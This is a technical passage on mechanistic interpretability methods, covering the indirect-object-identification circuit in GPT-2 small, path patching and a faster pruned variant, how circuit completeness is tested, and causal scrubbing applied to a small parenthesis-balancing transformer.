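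The S-Inhibition Heads mostly attend to the second "John", with an average weight of 0.51, but their output contains the position of the first, which they must get from other heads. Patching into their values had the largest effect and patching into their queries had no significant effect, so the researchers looked for heads that act at the second "John", and again found four. Heads 0.1 and 3.0, which they called Duplicate Token Heads, attend from the second "John" to the first. Heads 5.5 and 6.9 attend to "went", the word after the first "John". They behave like induction heads, which attend to the token that followed an earlier occurrence of the current one, usually to predict that it will follow again.

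In this task, the two induction heads appear to supply a pointer to the first "John" rather than a prediction. Patching the S-Inhibition Heads directly lowered the logit difference. Wang and colleagues got at least 88% of that drop by patching the Duplicate Token and Induction Heads with outputs that had the wrong position, but less than 8% with outputs from a sentence that had a different subject in the same positions.

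For an induction head to attend to "went", the position of "went" must contain information about the word before it. Wang and colleagues patched paths into the Induction Heads' keys at that position and found heads 2.2 and 4.11, which both mainly attend to the previous token. When they patched paths into the queries, they found no component with a significant effect. These results agree with Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues' initial hypothesis about induction in another model, that the key depends on a previous-token head and the query depends only on the current token.

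### The 26 heads

The complete circuit also includes eight backup heads and three less clear-cut heads (0.10, 5.8 and 5.9), which act through the S-Inhibition Heads' keys. The last column below gives the circuit's logit difference when mean ablation removes a whole group. With all groups present, the difference is about 3.10.

| Group | Heads | Role | Receiver that revealed it | Logit difference without the group |
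|---|---|---|---|---|
| Previous Token | 2.2, 4.11 | Mark "went" as following "John" | Induction Heads' keys | 1.31 |
| Duplicate Token | 0.1, 0.10, 3.0 | Detect that "John" has occurred before | S-Inhibition values and keys | 0.60 |
| Induction | 5.5, 5.8, 5.9, 6.9 | Detect the repeat by attending to "went" | S-Inhibition values and keys | 0.97 |
| S-Inhibition | 7.3, 7.9, 8.6, 8.10 | Steer the Name Movers away from "John" | Name Movers' queries | 0.24 |
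| Name Mover | 9.6, 9.9, 10.0 | Copy "Mary" to the output | Logits | 2.11 |
| Negative Name Mover | 10.7, 11.10 | Lower the logit of the name they attend to | Logits | 4.07 |
| Backup Name Mover | 9.0 and 9.7; 10.1, 10.2, 10.6 and 10.10; 11.2 and 11.9 | Mostly copy names when the Name Movers are missing | Logits, after removing the Name Movers | – |

The paper lists 26 heads, although the conference abstract by Wang and colleagues counts 28. The 26 make up 18% of the model's 144 heads, but only 1.1% of the possible combinations of head and token position. *ObserverBench* (2026) still uses the primary, backup and negative name movers as known groups for testing methods that predict the effect of an ablation.

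If GPT-2 small finds the answer by avoiding the repeated name, as the circuit suggests, repeating "Mary" as well should cause errors. Wang and colleagues tested this by inserting sentences such as "Mary had a good day" before the final clause. The model then ranked the wrong name above the right one 23.4% of the time, up from 0.7%. Inserting the same sentences about John gave an error rate of 0.4%, so the extra sentence alone was not the cause. They acknowledge that someone could have found these examples without the circuit.

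Other researchers have since traced paths backwards in the same way. *Circuit Component Reuse Across Tasks in Transformer Language Models* (2023) describes a loop that patches the path from each head to the logits, selects the heads with the largest effects, and then patches the paths from each head to those. *Reasoning Circuits in Language Models* (2024) applies path patching to syllogisms. One important head, 11.10, depended strongly on heads 5.8, 6.1, 6.15 and 7.2, whose attention patterns identified them as induction heads. This head 11.10 is not the one in GPT-2 small, which has no head 6.15.

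Dunefsky and Cohan (2024) studied how GPT-Neo-1.3B, which has 24 layers of 16 heads, predicts "she" or "he" after a gendered name. Patching head 17.14 changed the logit difference by 5.0, 13.11 by 3.1 and 15.13 by 1.2, while the fourth-largest effect was 0.6. They had also estimated the heads' importance mostly from the model's weights, which ranked 18.11 first, but path patching did not place that head in the top four. The estimate leaves out how the model computes where to attend, which may explain the difference. Path patching on one pair of prompts also pointed to a longer path, 6.6→9.1→13.11.

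### What ablation would have missed

Knocking out all three Name Movers in the full model lowers the logit difference by only 5%, because the backup heads compensate. A researcher who relied on ablation might have discarded the heads that normally do the copying. Path patching into the logits found them because it freezes the other heads, which stops later ones from responding.

Ablation would also show only the net effect of heads 0.1 and 3.0, which raise the logit difference through the S-Inhibition Heads' values but lower it through their keys. The table shows that the circuit nearly fails without the S-Inhibition Heads, but not that they work by changing the Name Movers' queries.

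However, Wang and colleagues checked the finished circuit by ablating heads, not paths. Mean-ablating everything outside the circuit left 87% of the original logit difference, but this test still lets the remaining heads interact in ways that the circuit diagram excludes. Variengien, one of the paper's co-authors, later ran a stricter test with causal scrubbing, which fed sentences with different names into all paths outside the diagram. The model kept 50% of the logit difference when the permitted paths could pass through any MLP, and 22% when only direct interactions between heads in the circuit were preserved.

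Part of the gap comes from the type of ablation, since resampling was more destructive here than averaging. The results were also very noisy. In both versions, the standard deviation across prompts was larger than the mean. Variengien's best guess is that the circuit is among the best small sets of paths for describing the behaviour, but that many other paths matter too. That seems fair, because the individual connections have good experimental support, but the claim that they account for nearly all of the behaviour depends on the more lenient test.

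### The cost of patching, and pruning heads first

All senders share runs 1 and 2, so each additional sender takes two more runs. Testing all 144 heads of GPT-2 small against one set of receivers takes 2 + 2 × 144 = 290 runs per pair of prompts, or 58,000 runs for 200 pairs. Testing all 28,512 connections between heads separately would take about 28,600 runs per pair, even if each sender's run 3 served all its receivers. Tracing backwards, as in the IOI search described above, takes about 1,400 runs per pair if each group of heads counts as one set of receivers. However, this search never tests a head that matters only through a receiver it has already dropped.

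*APP* (Andersen, Rudman and colleagues, 2025) reduces the computation further by pruning heads before patching. Its method, Accelerated Path Patching, starts with an existing pruning algorithm called FLAP, which scores each head by the size of its weights and activations and removes the lowest-scoring ones. FLAP needs only a few forward passes but often removes heads that are active only on a particular task. The method therefore adds a contrastive version, which multiplies the weights by the difference between activations on the clean and counterfactual prompts. This favours heads whose behaviour depends on the prompt, such as induction heads, but can discard useful heads that behave the same on both prompts, such as previous-token heads. Accelerated Path Patching runs both versions, keeps every head that either one retains, and applies path patching to those.

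The patching stage is automatic. It starts with the logits and selects heads whose effects differ from the average by a chosen number of standard deviations, with a stricter threshold in early layers. Each selected head then becomes a receiver. The search stops at a receiver if no head's effect on it exceeds a minimum size.

Andersen and colleagues tested GPT-2 small, GPT-2 large, Qwen2.5-0.5B and Qwen2.5-7B on five tasks: IOI, choosing a later year, choosing a gendered pronoun, completing a repeated name, and completing the documentation of a Python function. Pruning removed 56% of the heads on average, and the full method was 59.63% to 93.27% faster than ordinary path patching. The time saved can exceed 56% because pruning removes both senders and receivers, so keeping 44% of the heads leaves only about 0.44², or 19%, of the pairs.

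The faster method finds somewhat different circuits. On average across the models and tasks, it found about 64% of the heads that ordinary path patching found, and about 72% of the heads it selected were also in the circuit from ordinary path patching. The next table shows three of the IOI results. To measure a circuit's performance, Andersen and colleagues set every head outside it to its counterfactual activation and calculated how much of the original logit difference remained.

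| Model | Heads, ordinary | Heads, accelerated | Ordinary heads recovered | Performance, ordinary | Performance, accelerated |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 small | 21 | 19 | 86% | 97% | 82% |
| GPT-2 large | 193 | 92 | 48% | 93% | 68% |
| Qwen2.5-0.5B | 62 | 36 | 56% | 76% | 76% |

Across all models and tasks, average performance was 70.4% for the accelerated method and 76.0% for ordinary path patching. Andersen and colleagues describe the overlap as substantial, but the accelerated method misses about a third of the heads, which is a serious loss if the aim is to explain a mechanism. Once pruning has removed a head, patching cannot recover it. The experiments also left out MLPs, and some tasks, such as recalling facts, rely heavily on them. Andersen and colleagues suggest that the same pruning step could speed up other methods, including automated searches over edges.

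Ordinary path patching is itself an uncertain standard for comparison. Manual path patching produced an IOI circuit of 15 heads for GPT-2 small, and the automatic version produced one of 21 heads. The two circuits share 14 heads. Changing the thresholds produced circuits ranging from 13 heads, which kept 27% of the full model's logit difference, to 115 heads, which reached 114% of it. A large circuit can exceed the full model's score if it leaves out heads that work against the answer. Andersen and colleagues note that the researcher must still choose between size and performance.

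## Testing a claim about a set of paths

Wang and colleagues patched the IOI connections in small groups but never tested whether the connections in their diagram were enough on their own. Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues generalised path patching so that one experiment can test a whole diagram. The researcher lists the paths that are supposed to matter, feeds the counterfactual input to every other path, and checks whether the output stays the same. Wang and colleagues had instead looked for large changes in the output, which indicated that the patched path was important.

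### The parts of a hypothesis

A hypothesis in this framework has four parts: a graph of the network's computation, a set of important paths through the graph, a distribution of input pairs, and a measure of how much two outputs differ. Each pair has a clean input and a counterfactual one. The measure, written δ, could be the absolute difference between two numbers or the KL divergence, which measures how far one probability distribution is from another.

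The graph limits what a researcher can claim. If each attention layer is a single node, a researcher can't choose a set of paths that isolates one head. A researcher can also rewrite the graph without changing what it computes, for instance by splitting a head's output into its average over the dataset and the remainder. The average is the same for every input, so resampling it has no effect, and the experiment tests only whether the remainder matters.

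The input pairs are part of the claim because Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues define a behaviour as what the model does on a specific dataset. A set of paths that accounts for the model's answers on one kind of prompt may fail on another.

### Giving each path its own input

Consider a network with two layers, f₀ and f₁, each with a skip connection that adds the layer's input to its output:

A = x + f₀(x)

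G(x) = f₁(A) + A

Let f₀(x) = 2x and f₁(z) = z². The clean input is 1 and the counterfactual input is 0. On the clean input, f₀ outputs 2, A is 3, f₁ outputs 9, and the network outputs 9 + 3 = 12. On the counterfactual input, all four values are 0.

Suppose a researcher suspects that both layers matter but that f₁ makes no use of f₀'s output. In other words, the path x→f₀→A→f₁ is unimportant. Replacing A tests too much, since every path goes through it. Replacing f₀'s output everywhere also removes what f₀ adds directly to the final sum. To isolate the path, we write the network out in full:

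G(x) = f₁(f₀(x) + x) + f₀(x) + x

The input appears four times, once for each path to the output. Giving each appearance its own label produces a function with four inputs:

G_T(x₀, x₁, x₂, x₃) = f₁(f₀(x₃) + x₂) + f₀(x₁) + x₀

If all four inputs are equal, G_T gives the same result as the original network. But the researcher can now set x₃ to 0 and leave the rest at 1.

| What the researcher replaces | Inputs set to 0 | Calculation | Output |
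|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | None | (2 + 1)² + 2 + 1 | 12 |
| A, everywhere | All four | (0 + 0)² + 0 + 0 | 0 |
| f₀'s output, everywhere | x₁ and x₃ | (0 + 1)² + 0 + 1 | 2 |
| f₁'s output | x₂ and x₃ | (0 + 0)² + 2 + 1 | 3 |
| Only the path x→f₀→A→f₁ | x₃ | (0 + 1)² + 2 + 1 | 4 |

The last row rejects the hypothesis. If f₁ had ignored f₀'s output, the result would have stayed at 12.

We can apply the same operation to the network's graph. Wherever a node's output goes to more than one place, we copy the node and everything that feeds into it, until each copy has only one destination. The result is the treeified graph, which has the output at its root and a separate copy of the input at the end of every branch.

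Barez and colleagues define path patching as patching a single edge, which is less specific. The edge from f₀ to A carries two of the four paths, so patching it gives 2, the same as replacing f₀'s output everywhere. Drawing a direct edge from f₀ to f₁ would solve this problem in this network. In a deeper network, an edge in the middle would still carry every path that combines a route into it with a route out of it.

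All unimportant paths receive the same counterfactual input. Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues defend this choice with an example in which three components compute the same function f and a later one averages their outputs. If all three receive the same counterfactual input, the average is f of that input, which the network could produce in normal use. If they receive three different inputs, the average is a mixture that might never occur in normal use and could disturb later layers.

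Sharing the input also means that two paths that cancel each other, such as the skip connection and f₀ when f₀(x) = −x, count as unimportant as a pair. If they cancel only on the tested dataset, the claim holds only there. Using two inputs per test saves computation, because the software can store and reuse intermediate results. Causal scrubbing is a more general test that also covers claims about what information a node carries, but it usually needs more inputs.

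### Scoring a hypothesis

In the strictest version of the test, the patched output must equal the original for every pair of inputs. Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues found this too demanding for modern networks, because it forces the researcher to use a very narrow dataset or include nearly every node. They measure the average difference instead. Write G_H(clean, cf) for the output when the important paths get the clean input and the others get the counterfactual one. The average unexplained effect of hypothesis H is

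AUE(H) = E[δ(G(clean), G_H(clean, cf))]

where E is the average over pairs. To turn this into a percentage, they divide it by the average total effect, which is the change from replacing the whole input:

ATE = E[δ(G(clean), G(cf))]

proportion explained = 1 − AUE(H) / ATE

For the hypothesis about f₀ and f₁, with one pair of inputs, the unexplained effect is 12 − 4 = 8 and the total effect is 12. The proportion explained is therefore 1 − 8/12, or 33%. This proportion is 100% if the researcher lists every path and 0% if they list none.

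The score can be negative if the list leaves out a path that offsets another. In the earlier example with b = −a and y = 3a + b, the output falls from 2 to 0 when a goes from 1 to 0. If the researcher lists only the path through B, the direct path contributes 0 and B still contributes −1, so the output is −1. The unexplained effect is 3 and the total effect is 2, so the proportion explained is −50%.

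Adding paths tends to raise the score, so Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues prefer the hypothesis with the lower unexplained effect only when both hypotheses have the same dataset and number of paths. A good average can also hide large errors on a few inputs, perhaps because the model handles those inputs by a different mechanism. *Data-driven Circuit Discovery for Interpretability of Language Models* (2026) similarly criticises standard circuit searches for returning one circuit per task, which assumes that the task has a single mechanism. The maximum unexplained effect may be more useful than the average when rare failures matter.

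The total effect can make a poor hypothesis look good. A language model's loss is usually the negative logarithm of the probability it gives to the correct next token. Suppose a task has two possible answers, and the model's loss is 0.1 normally but 10 with an unrelated counterfactual input, which makes it confidently give the wrong answer. A hypothesis that leaves the loss at 2 explains 1 − 1.9/9.9, or 81%, of the effect. But giving each answer a probability of one half would produce a loss of only 0.69, so the patched model does much worse than chance. In such cases, Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues suggest comparing with the loss from this uniform guess, or from giving each answer a probability equal to its frequency.

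### Induction heads

Their main experiment tests the standard explanation of induction heads, which complete repeated sequences. GPT-2 splits the name "Nathan" into the tokens "N" and "athan". Given only "N", it predicts several common continuations, including "athan" and "ancy". Given "Nathan and Mary went to the store. N", it assigns a much higher probability to "athan".

Elhage and colleagues explained this behaviour with two heads in different layers. In the simplest version, it works as follows:

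1. At "athan", a previous-token head attends to "N" and adds a vector to the residual stream that records which token came before.
2. At the second "N", an induction head in a later layer forms a query from the current token. The query matches the key at "athan", because that key contains the information that "N" came before.
3. The induction head attends to "athan" and copies it to the output, which raises the logit of "athan".

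Researchers first found induction heads in small models, and *Mechanistic Indicators of Understanding in Large Language Models* (2025) notes that the evidence for their role in large ones is mainly behavioural. Ablation provides some causal evidence for models of intermediate size. *A circuit for predicting hierarchical structure in-context in Large Language Models* (2025) set the output of every induction head to zero while models predicted artificial token sequences. The performance of models with 0.5 and 1.5 billion parameters fell to chance, and a 3-billion-parameter model did much worse but stayed above chance. Removing the same number of randomly chosen other heads had little effect. These results support the claim that induction heads matter, but not that their keys come from a previous-token head or that their queries come from the current token alone.

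### Testing the standard explanation

Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues tested those claims in a transformer with two attention layers, eight heads per layer and no MLPs. They had trained it on OpenWebText, a collection of web pages. The model supplies positional information to queries and keys but not to values, so position never enters the residual stream. They used the attention patterns to identify head 0.0 as a previous-token head and heads 1.5 and 1.6 as induction heads.

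The experiments used the first 300 tokens of each of 100,000 held-out texts, with random other texts as counterfactuals. The researchers used the loss on each token as the output, so paths that only moved probability among wrong answers had no measured effect. As a baseline, they patched every path through the two induction heads, which changed the loss by an average of 0.702 per token. The percentages below use this baseline in place of the total effect, so a score of 0% means a hypothesis does no better than assuming the induction heads are irrelevant.

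One of their examples is a song lyric that contains "I missed you so bad I missed you so". After the first "so", the model predicts "much", but after the second it correctly predicts "bad". The standard explanation makes three claims about what the induction heads use here:

- The value at "bad" depends only on the embedding of "bad", which arrives by the skip connection.
- The query at the second "so" depends only on the embedding of "so".
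- The key at "bad" depends only on the output of the previous-token head.

The value and query claims each allow one path. The key claim allows 13, because the researchers did not yet require the previous-token head to use only the previous token. To test the value claim, they patched all paths from the first layer's heads into the value and left the queries and keys alone. The value claim explained 64.1% of the effect, the query claim 48.7% and the key claim 53.3%, but all three together explained only 28.2%. Each separate test is lenient because the other two inputs to the induction heads are left unpatched.

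The first refinement adds routes through the other heads in the first layer. When one of these heads attends to its own position, its output is a fixed linear transformation of the normalised embedding there. Several heads do this often, so the induction heads could have learned to use the transformed embedding along with the original. Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues therefore allowed the current token to reach the query through any of the eight first-layer heads. They computed the query from a spliced text, with the last token from the clean input and all earlier tokens from the counterfactual. They made the same change for the value at "bad". For the key, they allowed all eight heads to carry information, but only from the token just before "bad".

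| Hypothesis | Value | Query | Key | All together |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Standard explanation | 64.1% | 48.7% | 53.3% | 28.2% |
| Routes through all first-layer heads | 86.2% | 72.6% | 55.8% | 48.6% |
| Matching on three tokens | – | – | – | 55.2% |
| Repetition of single tokens by head 1.5 | – | – | – | 73.5% |

The key's score hardly improved, which suggested that tokens further back were useful. Head 0.6 attends to several recent tokens, so the model might match longer sequences, such as "missed you so" rather than only "so". Letting the queries and keys use a window of three tokens, the shortest that worked well, raised their joint score from 52.5% to 59.5%, and the full hypothesis reached 55.2%. *Induction in Both Directions* (2026) found a comparable mechanism in small diffusion language models, which fill in masked tokens using the text on both sides. One early head attends to the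 token left of the mask and another to the token right of it, and the results suggest a total window of about five tokens.

### Finding what the hypothesis leaves out

At this point, the hypothesis included every path that should matter for induction, yet it missed almost half of the effect. To find out where it failed, the researchers used path patching attribution. They fixed one clean text, sampled many counterfactual ones, and calculated for each token

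E[loss of the patched model − loss of the original model]

This formula does not take an absolute value, so the score is positive when the patched model predicts the token worse and negative when it predicts the token better. Colouring the tokens by score shows which predictions depend on the omitted paths.

One test used a newspaper article about the musician Jon Batiste and patched all paths through head 1.5 that the hypothesis left out. The article mentions the Newport Folk Festival and then the Newport Jazz Festival. After the second "Newport", the original model wrongly predicts "Folk" by induction. The patched model is worse at induction, so it has a lower loss on "Jazz".

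The patched model also had a higher loss when predicting words like "Newport" that had already appeared in the text. Induction helps little here, because the word before "Newport" is "the" both times, and many other words also follow "the" in the article. Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues proposed that head 1.5 also raises the probability of tokens that have already occurred, especially those that tend to recur. They call this simpler behaviour parroting. The head repeatedly attends to names such as "Brazil" and "UFC" regardless of the current token, which fits this account.

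They then scored the hypothesis on two subsets of the data: tokens for which induction is helpful, and tokens that had appeared earlier in the text, excluding the 200 most common ones. The average unexplained effect was 0.219 against a baseline of 0.907 on the first subset, and 0.777 against 1.444 on the second, so the hypothesis explained 76% and 46% of the effect, respectively. The same calculation for the full dataset, using 0.244 and 0.432, gives 44% rather than the reported 55.2%, so these three percentages are safer to compare only with one another. That comparison still supports the idea that the hypothesis mainly missed repetition.

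Head 1.5 can parrot a word only if its key at the word's earlier position depends on the word itself, but the hypothesis had allowed the key to depend only on the tokens before that word. Adding the paths from the word to the head's key raised the score to 73.5%.

The cause of the remaining 26.5% is unclear, but *Causal scrubbing results on induction heads*, an earlier study of what appears to be the same model, suggests a possible explanation. Some first-layer heads, mainly 0.2 and 0.5, often attend to every earlier copy of the current token. On the clean text, their output is much the same as if they had attended only to the current token. If the earlier text comes from a counterfactual, those copies disappear and the heads attend elsewhere. The spliced text in the query test would cause this problem. In the earlier study, no longer patching these heads and the previous-token head raised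 the score from 76% to 91%.

These scores are not directly comparable with 73.5%, because the earlier study counted only predictions made after tokens for which induction tends to help, and reported that including all tokens lowers the score. It also compared average losses, so improvements on some tokens could cancel errors on others. The two studies still agree on the main result, since the earlier one scored the standard explanation at only 35% and also found that the queries and keys needed the last three tokens.

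### Sufficient paths and complete lists

A high proportion explained means that the listed paths are sufficient to reproduce the behaviour on the tested inputs, but the list may be incomplete. Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues illustrate this with a majority vote among identical components.

Suppose that five components each output "Mary" on the clean prompt and "John" on the counterfactual one, and the model outputs the majority choice. If a researcher lists three of the components as important and patches the other two, three still output "Mary", so the model does too and the unexplained effect is zero. The same is true of any three, so ten different three-component lists explain 100% of the behaviour. A list of all five gets the same score, but the usual preference for fewer paths rules it out, even though the two omitted components have the same role as the other three.

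Real components are more likely to contribute to a total that then saturates. Suppose each of the five adds 3 to a sum on the clean prompt and −3 on the counterfactual one, and the output is the sigmoid of the sum, a function that levels off at 0 and 1. With all five clean, the output is sigmoid(15), or almost exactly 1. With three clean and two counterfactual, it is sigmoid(3), or 0.953, so a list of three explains about 95% of the effect. Adding the fourth component raises this to 99.99%, and the fifth adds almost nothing.

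*Rethinking Circuit Completeness in Language Models* (Chen, Yang and colleagues, 2025) compares two common tests for completeness. The first, from Wang and colleagues, removes the same components from the circuit and the full model and checks whether the two still behave alike. The three-voter list does not pass this test. Removing one of its voters leaves the circuit with only two votes for Mary, so it fails, while the full model still has four and succeeds. But a circuit of 26 heads has about 67 million possible subsets to remove, so researchers can try only a sample.

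The second test is to remove the whole circuit from the model and check that the behaviour disappears. This takes much less compute, but the three-voter list passes because the remaining two voters can't form a majority. The test works better when any single component is enough to produce the behaviour, because a component missing from the list then keeps the model working after the circuit is removed.

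Chen, Yang and colleagues call a node that needs only one of its inputs an OR gate. A search that noises one edge at a time discards the first edge it tests, because another still works, and keeps the last, so the result depends on the order of testing. They combined noising with denoising and tested this on three tasks in GPT-2 small, including IOI. Removing the resulting circuits did more damage than removing circuits of the same size found by noising alone, and the circuits varied less across 30 random seeds. But both kinds of circuit reproduced the model's behaviour about equally well, so a test of sufficiency would not have distinguished the more complete ones. The combination could still miss two of the five voters, since restoring one or two votes for Mary does not change the majority either.

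Many circuits pass the removal test. In *Many Circuits, One Mechanism* (2026), removing the circuit reduced accuracy to 0.0% in 69 of 75 cases and to 0.44% in the other six. *Where Animacy Lives in Large Language Models* (2026) searched again after removing the circuit, to see if another one could take over, and found almost nothing in any of four models. This is good evidence against a separate backup that this search method could detect, but weaker evidence that the first circuit was complete, because a second search would also find nothing among the two leftover voters.

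Chen, Jin and colleagues (2026), in *All Circuits Lead to Rome*, searched for alternative circuits by penalising the reuse of edges from an earlier result. In GPT-2, they found two IOI circuits with 1,158 and 1,289 edges that had only 96 edges in common. Keeping either circuit and setting all other edges to zero gave 100% accuracy in choosing the right name. Removing either circuit from the model lowered accuracy to about 46%, slightly below the 50% expected from guessing. Both circuits therefore pass the tests for sufficiency and removal, even though each omits more than 90% of the other. Over 20 searches, the number of edges common to all the circuits fell to 11.

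From these 11, the researchers extracted three edges that alone produced the right name 86.7% of the time. Removing any one of them from the full model left accuracy at 99.8% or higher, but removing any two reduced it to about 31%. The three edges form a single chain, from the input to the first MLP, from there to the value input of head 10.7, and from that head to the output. Removing any one edge breaks this chain, yet accuracy stays high, so the model must have other routes to the right answer. Removing a second edge must damage those routes too.

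## Causal scrubbing: testing what information each path carries

Two networks can use the same paths and still compute different things along them. Suppose a network decides whether a string of parentheses is balanced, and the only possible inputs are "()", "((", "))" and ")(". Only the first is balanced. Let o be 1 if the string starts with "(" and 0 otherwise, and let e be 1 if it ends with ")" and 0 otherwise. Components A and B each take the whole string as input, and the network classifies the string as balanced if their outputs add up to more than 1.5.

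| Network | A computes | B computes |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | o | e |
| 2 | o × e | e |

Both networks classify all four strings correctly, and both need the paths through A and B. If a researcher lists these two paths as important, path patching has nothing left to replace, so both networks get a perfect score. Splitting the input into single characters would distinguish the networks, because A uses the second character only in network 2. But splitting wouldn't help with a feature like "equal numbers of ( and )", which depends on every character.

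Causal scrubbing tests claims about which features each path carries, as well as which paths matter. Chan, Garriga-Alonso and colleagues introduced it at Redwood Research, an AI safety research organisation, in *Rigorously Testing Interpretability Hypotheses Using Causal Scrubbing* (2022). The researcher states which feature each component computes, and the algorithm replaces the component's activation with its activation on a random input that has the same feature value. If A only computes o, replacing its output on "()" with its output on "((" should not worsen the network's performance, but in network 2 it does.

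### The model, the interpretation and the mapping

The aim is to explain the average of some function f over a dataset. Usually f is the model's loss, so it takes in the correct label as well as the input. A hypothesis has three parts:

- G is a graph of the computation that produces f. The researcher can rewrite it, for example by splitting a layer into heads, as long as f stays the same on every input.
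- I is the interpretation, usually a much smaller graph, whose nodes compute features that a person can understand.
- c is a mapping from I to G. It pairs each node of I with a different node of G, and every edge in I needs a matching edge in G.

Nodes of G that have no partner in I are unimportant according to the hypothesis.

The mapping contains no rule for translating o = 1 into a particular activation, so the algorithm can't check such a rule. It checks the weaker claim that two inputs with the same feature value produce interchangeable activations. A feature therefore affects the test only through the way it divides the dataset:

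| Node | Feature | Inputs that count as equivalent |
|---|---|---|
| A | o | "()" and "((", or "))" and ")(" |
| B | e | "()" and "))", or "((" and ")(" |
| Output | Balanced | "()" alone, or the other three |

The feature "starts with )" divides the strings in the same way as o, so causal scrubbing can't tell the two apart.

### The algorithm

In the steps below, a node's parents are the nodes whose outputs enter it directly.

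1. Draw a reference input at random and keep its label for scoring.
2. Start at the output. For each parent in the hypothesis, draw a new input at random from those that match the reference on that parent's feature.
3. Move to each of these parents, treat its new input as the reference, and repeat the procedure for its own parents until every path reaches the input.
4. For the parents that the hypothesis leaves out, draw one input from the whole dataset and use their activations on it. The omitted parents of one node share this input, but each node gets its own draw.
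5. Compute every node from the values of its parents, and record the loss at the output.
6. Repeat with many references and average the losses.

Suppose the reference is "()". The algorithm can draw "()" or "((" for A, and "()" or "))" for B. In this example, it draws "((" for A and "))" for B. If the researcher also claims that A uses only the first character, the algorithm goes one level deeper. It takes A's first character from any string that starts with "(" and A's second character from any string, so A might receive its first "(" from "()" and its second "(" from ")(".

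In network 1, A and B both output 1, so the network answers "balanced". This is correct for the reference, although neither component received a balanced string. Every other draw also reproduces the original answer, so accuracy stays at 100%. In network 2, A outputs 0 on "((", so the sum is 1 and the network gives the wrong answer. This happens on half the draws when the reference is "()" and never for the other three references, so accuracy falls to 87.5%.

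Resampling the whole residual stream at one site can't distinguish the networks this way. If A and B take their input from the same stream, replacing it with its value on "((" changes the input to both. The sum then falls to 1 in network 1 and to 0 in network 2, so both answer "unbalanced". Only a replacement taken from "()" itself would preserve both o and e, and it would change nothing. Causal scrubbing can give A and B different strings because it works on the treeified graph, where each path has its own copy of the input.

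The paper's pseudocode contains a mistake. It draws a separate input for each parent but only requires that input to match the reference on the current node's feature. If the reference is ")(", A could receive "((" and B "))", because all three strings are unbalanced. Network 1 would wrongly output "balanced", and a correct hypothesis would fail. The paper's written description and its experiments match inputs on the parent's feature, as in step 2.

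Chan and colleagues prove that the draws preserve how often each combination of features arrives at a node. In the example, o = 1 and e = 1 occur together a quarter of the time, as they do in the dataset. The draws are otherwise as random as possible, which makes the test strict.

Causal scrubbing resamples activations instead of setting them to zero or an average because the claim being tested is only that a component carries no relevant information, and deleting the component tests something else. For example, a model might normally use one module but switch to a backup when that module outputs zero. Zero ablation would activate the backup and make the first module look useless. A resampled activation looks normal but has the wrong content, so the backup stays off and the model's performance drops.

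### The percentage of loss recovered

The score compares the scrubbed model with the original and with a baseline in which the researcher shuffles the labels:

loss recovered = (shuffled loss − scrubbed loss) / (shuffled loss − original loss)

We can use accuracy in the same way for the small example. Shuffling the labels gives 62.5%, so the hypothesis recovers (87.5 − 62.5) / (100 − 62.5), or 67%, of network 2's accuracy. It scores this high despite its false claim about A because o and o × e agree on three of the four strings. Chan and colleagues warn that the percentage can be negative or exceed 100%, so it is not a true fraction, and they use it mainly to compare hypotheses.

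### The parenthesis study

Their main test case is a small transformer that classifies strings of up to 40 parentheses as balanced or unbalanced. It has three layers with two heads each and, unlike GPT-2, lets tokens attend to later tokens as well as earlier ones. The model gives its answer at position 0, which holds a marker token placed before the string. The experiments used randomly generated strings, about 26% of which were balanced. The model is 99.99% accurate on these strings.

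Earlier work by the same group had suggested how the model does this. Let pᵢ be the proportion of "(" among the parentheses from position i to the end. A string is balanced if it passes two tests:

- The count test requires p₁ = 0.5, so the whole string has equal numbers of "(" and ")".
- The horizon test requires pᵢ ≤ 0.5 at every position, so no ending of the string has more "(" than ")".

Head 0.0 seemed to compute the proportions by attending about equally to its own position and all later ones. The MLPs in the first two layers then turned the proportions into passes and failures. Heads 1.0 and 2.0 appeared to bring the result of the count test to position 0, while head 2.1 did the same for the horizon test.

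The first experiment tested only the last of these steps. For each reference string, the algorithm drew separate strings for heads 1.0 and 2.0 that matched its count result, and a string for head 2.1 that matched its horizon result. Every other component that directly feeds the output received a random string. This hypothesis recovered 88% of the loss, but the scrubbed model did poorly on balanced strings, with a loss of 1.31 against 0.25 on unbalanced ones.

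The count test was slightly wrong because heads 1.0 and 2.0 also respond to whether the string starts with "(". Under the first hypothesis, a string like "))((" could replace a balanced one because it has equal numbers of each parenthesis, but that string made the heads signal "unbalanced". Adding the condition on the first parenthesis halved the loss on balanced strings to 0.65 and raised the score to 93%.

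The later experiments made more specific claims about how each head gets its information. Each one builds on the version with the first-parenthesis condition.

| Hypothesis | Loss | Loss recovered | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original model | 0.0003 | 100% | 100% |
| Shuffled labels | 4.30 | 0% | 61% |
| Count and horizon tests | 0.52 | 88% | 88% |
| First parenthesis must also be "(" | 0.30 | 93% | 91% |
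| Heads 1.0 and 2.0 depend on head 0.0 | 0.55 | 88% | 87% |
| Head 0.0 encodes the proportion along a line | 0.53 | 88% | 87% |
| Head 2.1 combines tests at each position | 0.97 | 77% | 85% |
| The same, with adjusted proportions | 0.68 | 84% | 88% |
| Linear encoding and adjusted proportions together | 1.22 | 72% | 82% |

Head 0.0's output should move along a straight line as the proportion changes, because the head's weights make it copy almost exactly opposite vectors from "(" and ")", with a cosine similarity of −0.995. The researchers rewrote the output as the predicted point on this line plus a remainder, and resampled the remainder freely. The score hardly changed, which supports the linear encoding. This result doesn't show that they had the right proportion for each string, which the previous experiment had already tested.

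Splitting head 2.1's input by position was a much harsher test. The algorithm drew a different string for each of up to 40 positions, requiring only that the string have the same horizon result at that position. Head 2.1 signals "unbalanced" if a single position looks wrong, so one bad draw often changed the answer. The loss on balanced strings rose to 3.61.

Part of the problem was that head 0.0 also attends to earlier positions, though less strongly. The researchers defined an adjusted proportion that gives these positions some weight, which raised the score from 77% to 84%. The adjustment can change the result at one position but never whether the string is classified as balanced. If the string passes the count test, an ending with more than half "(" must follow a beginning with less than half. The ending still has more weight per token, so the adjusted proportion is above 0.5 exactly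 when the original one is. If the string fails the count test, it is unbalanced regardless of the adjusted proportion.

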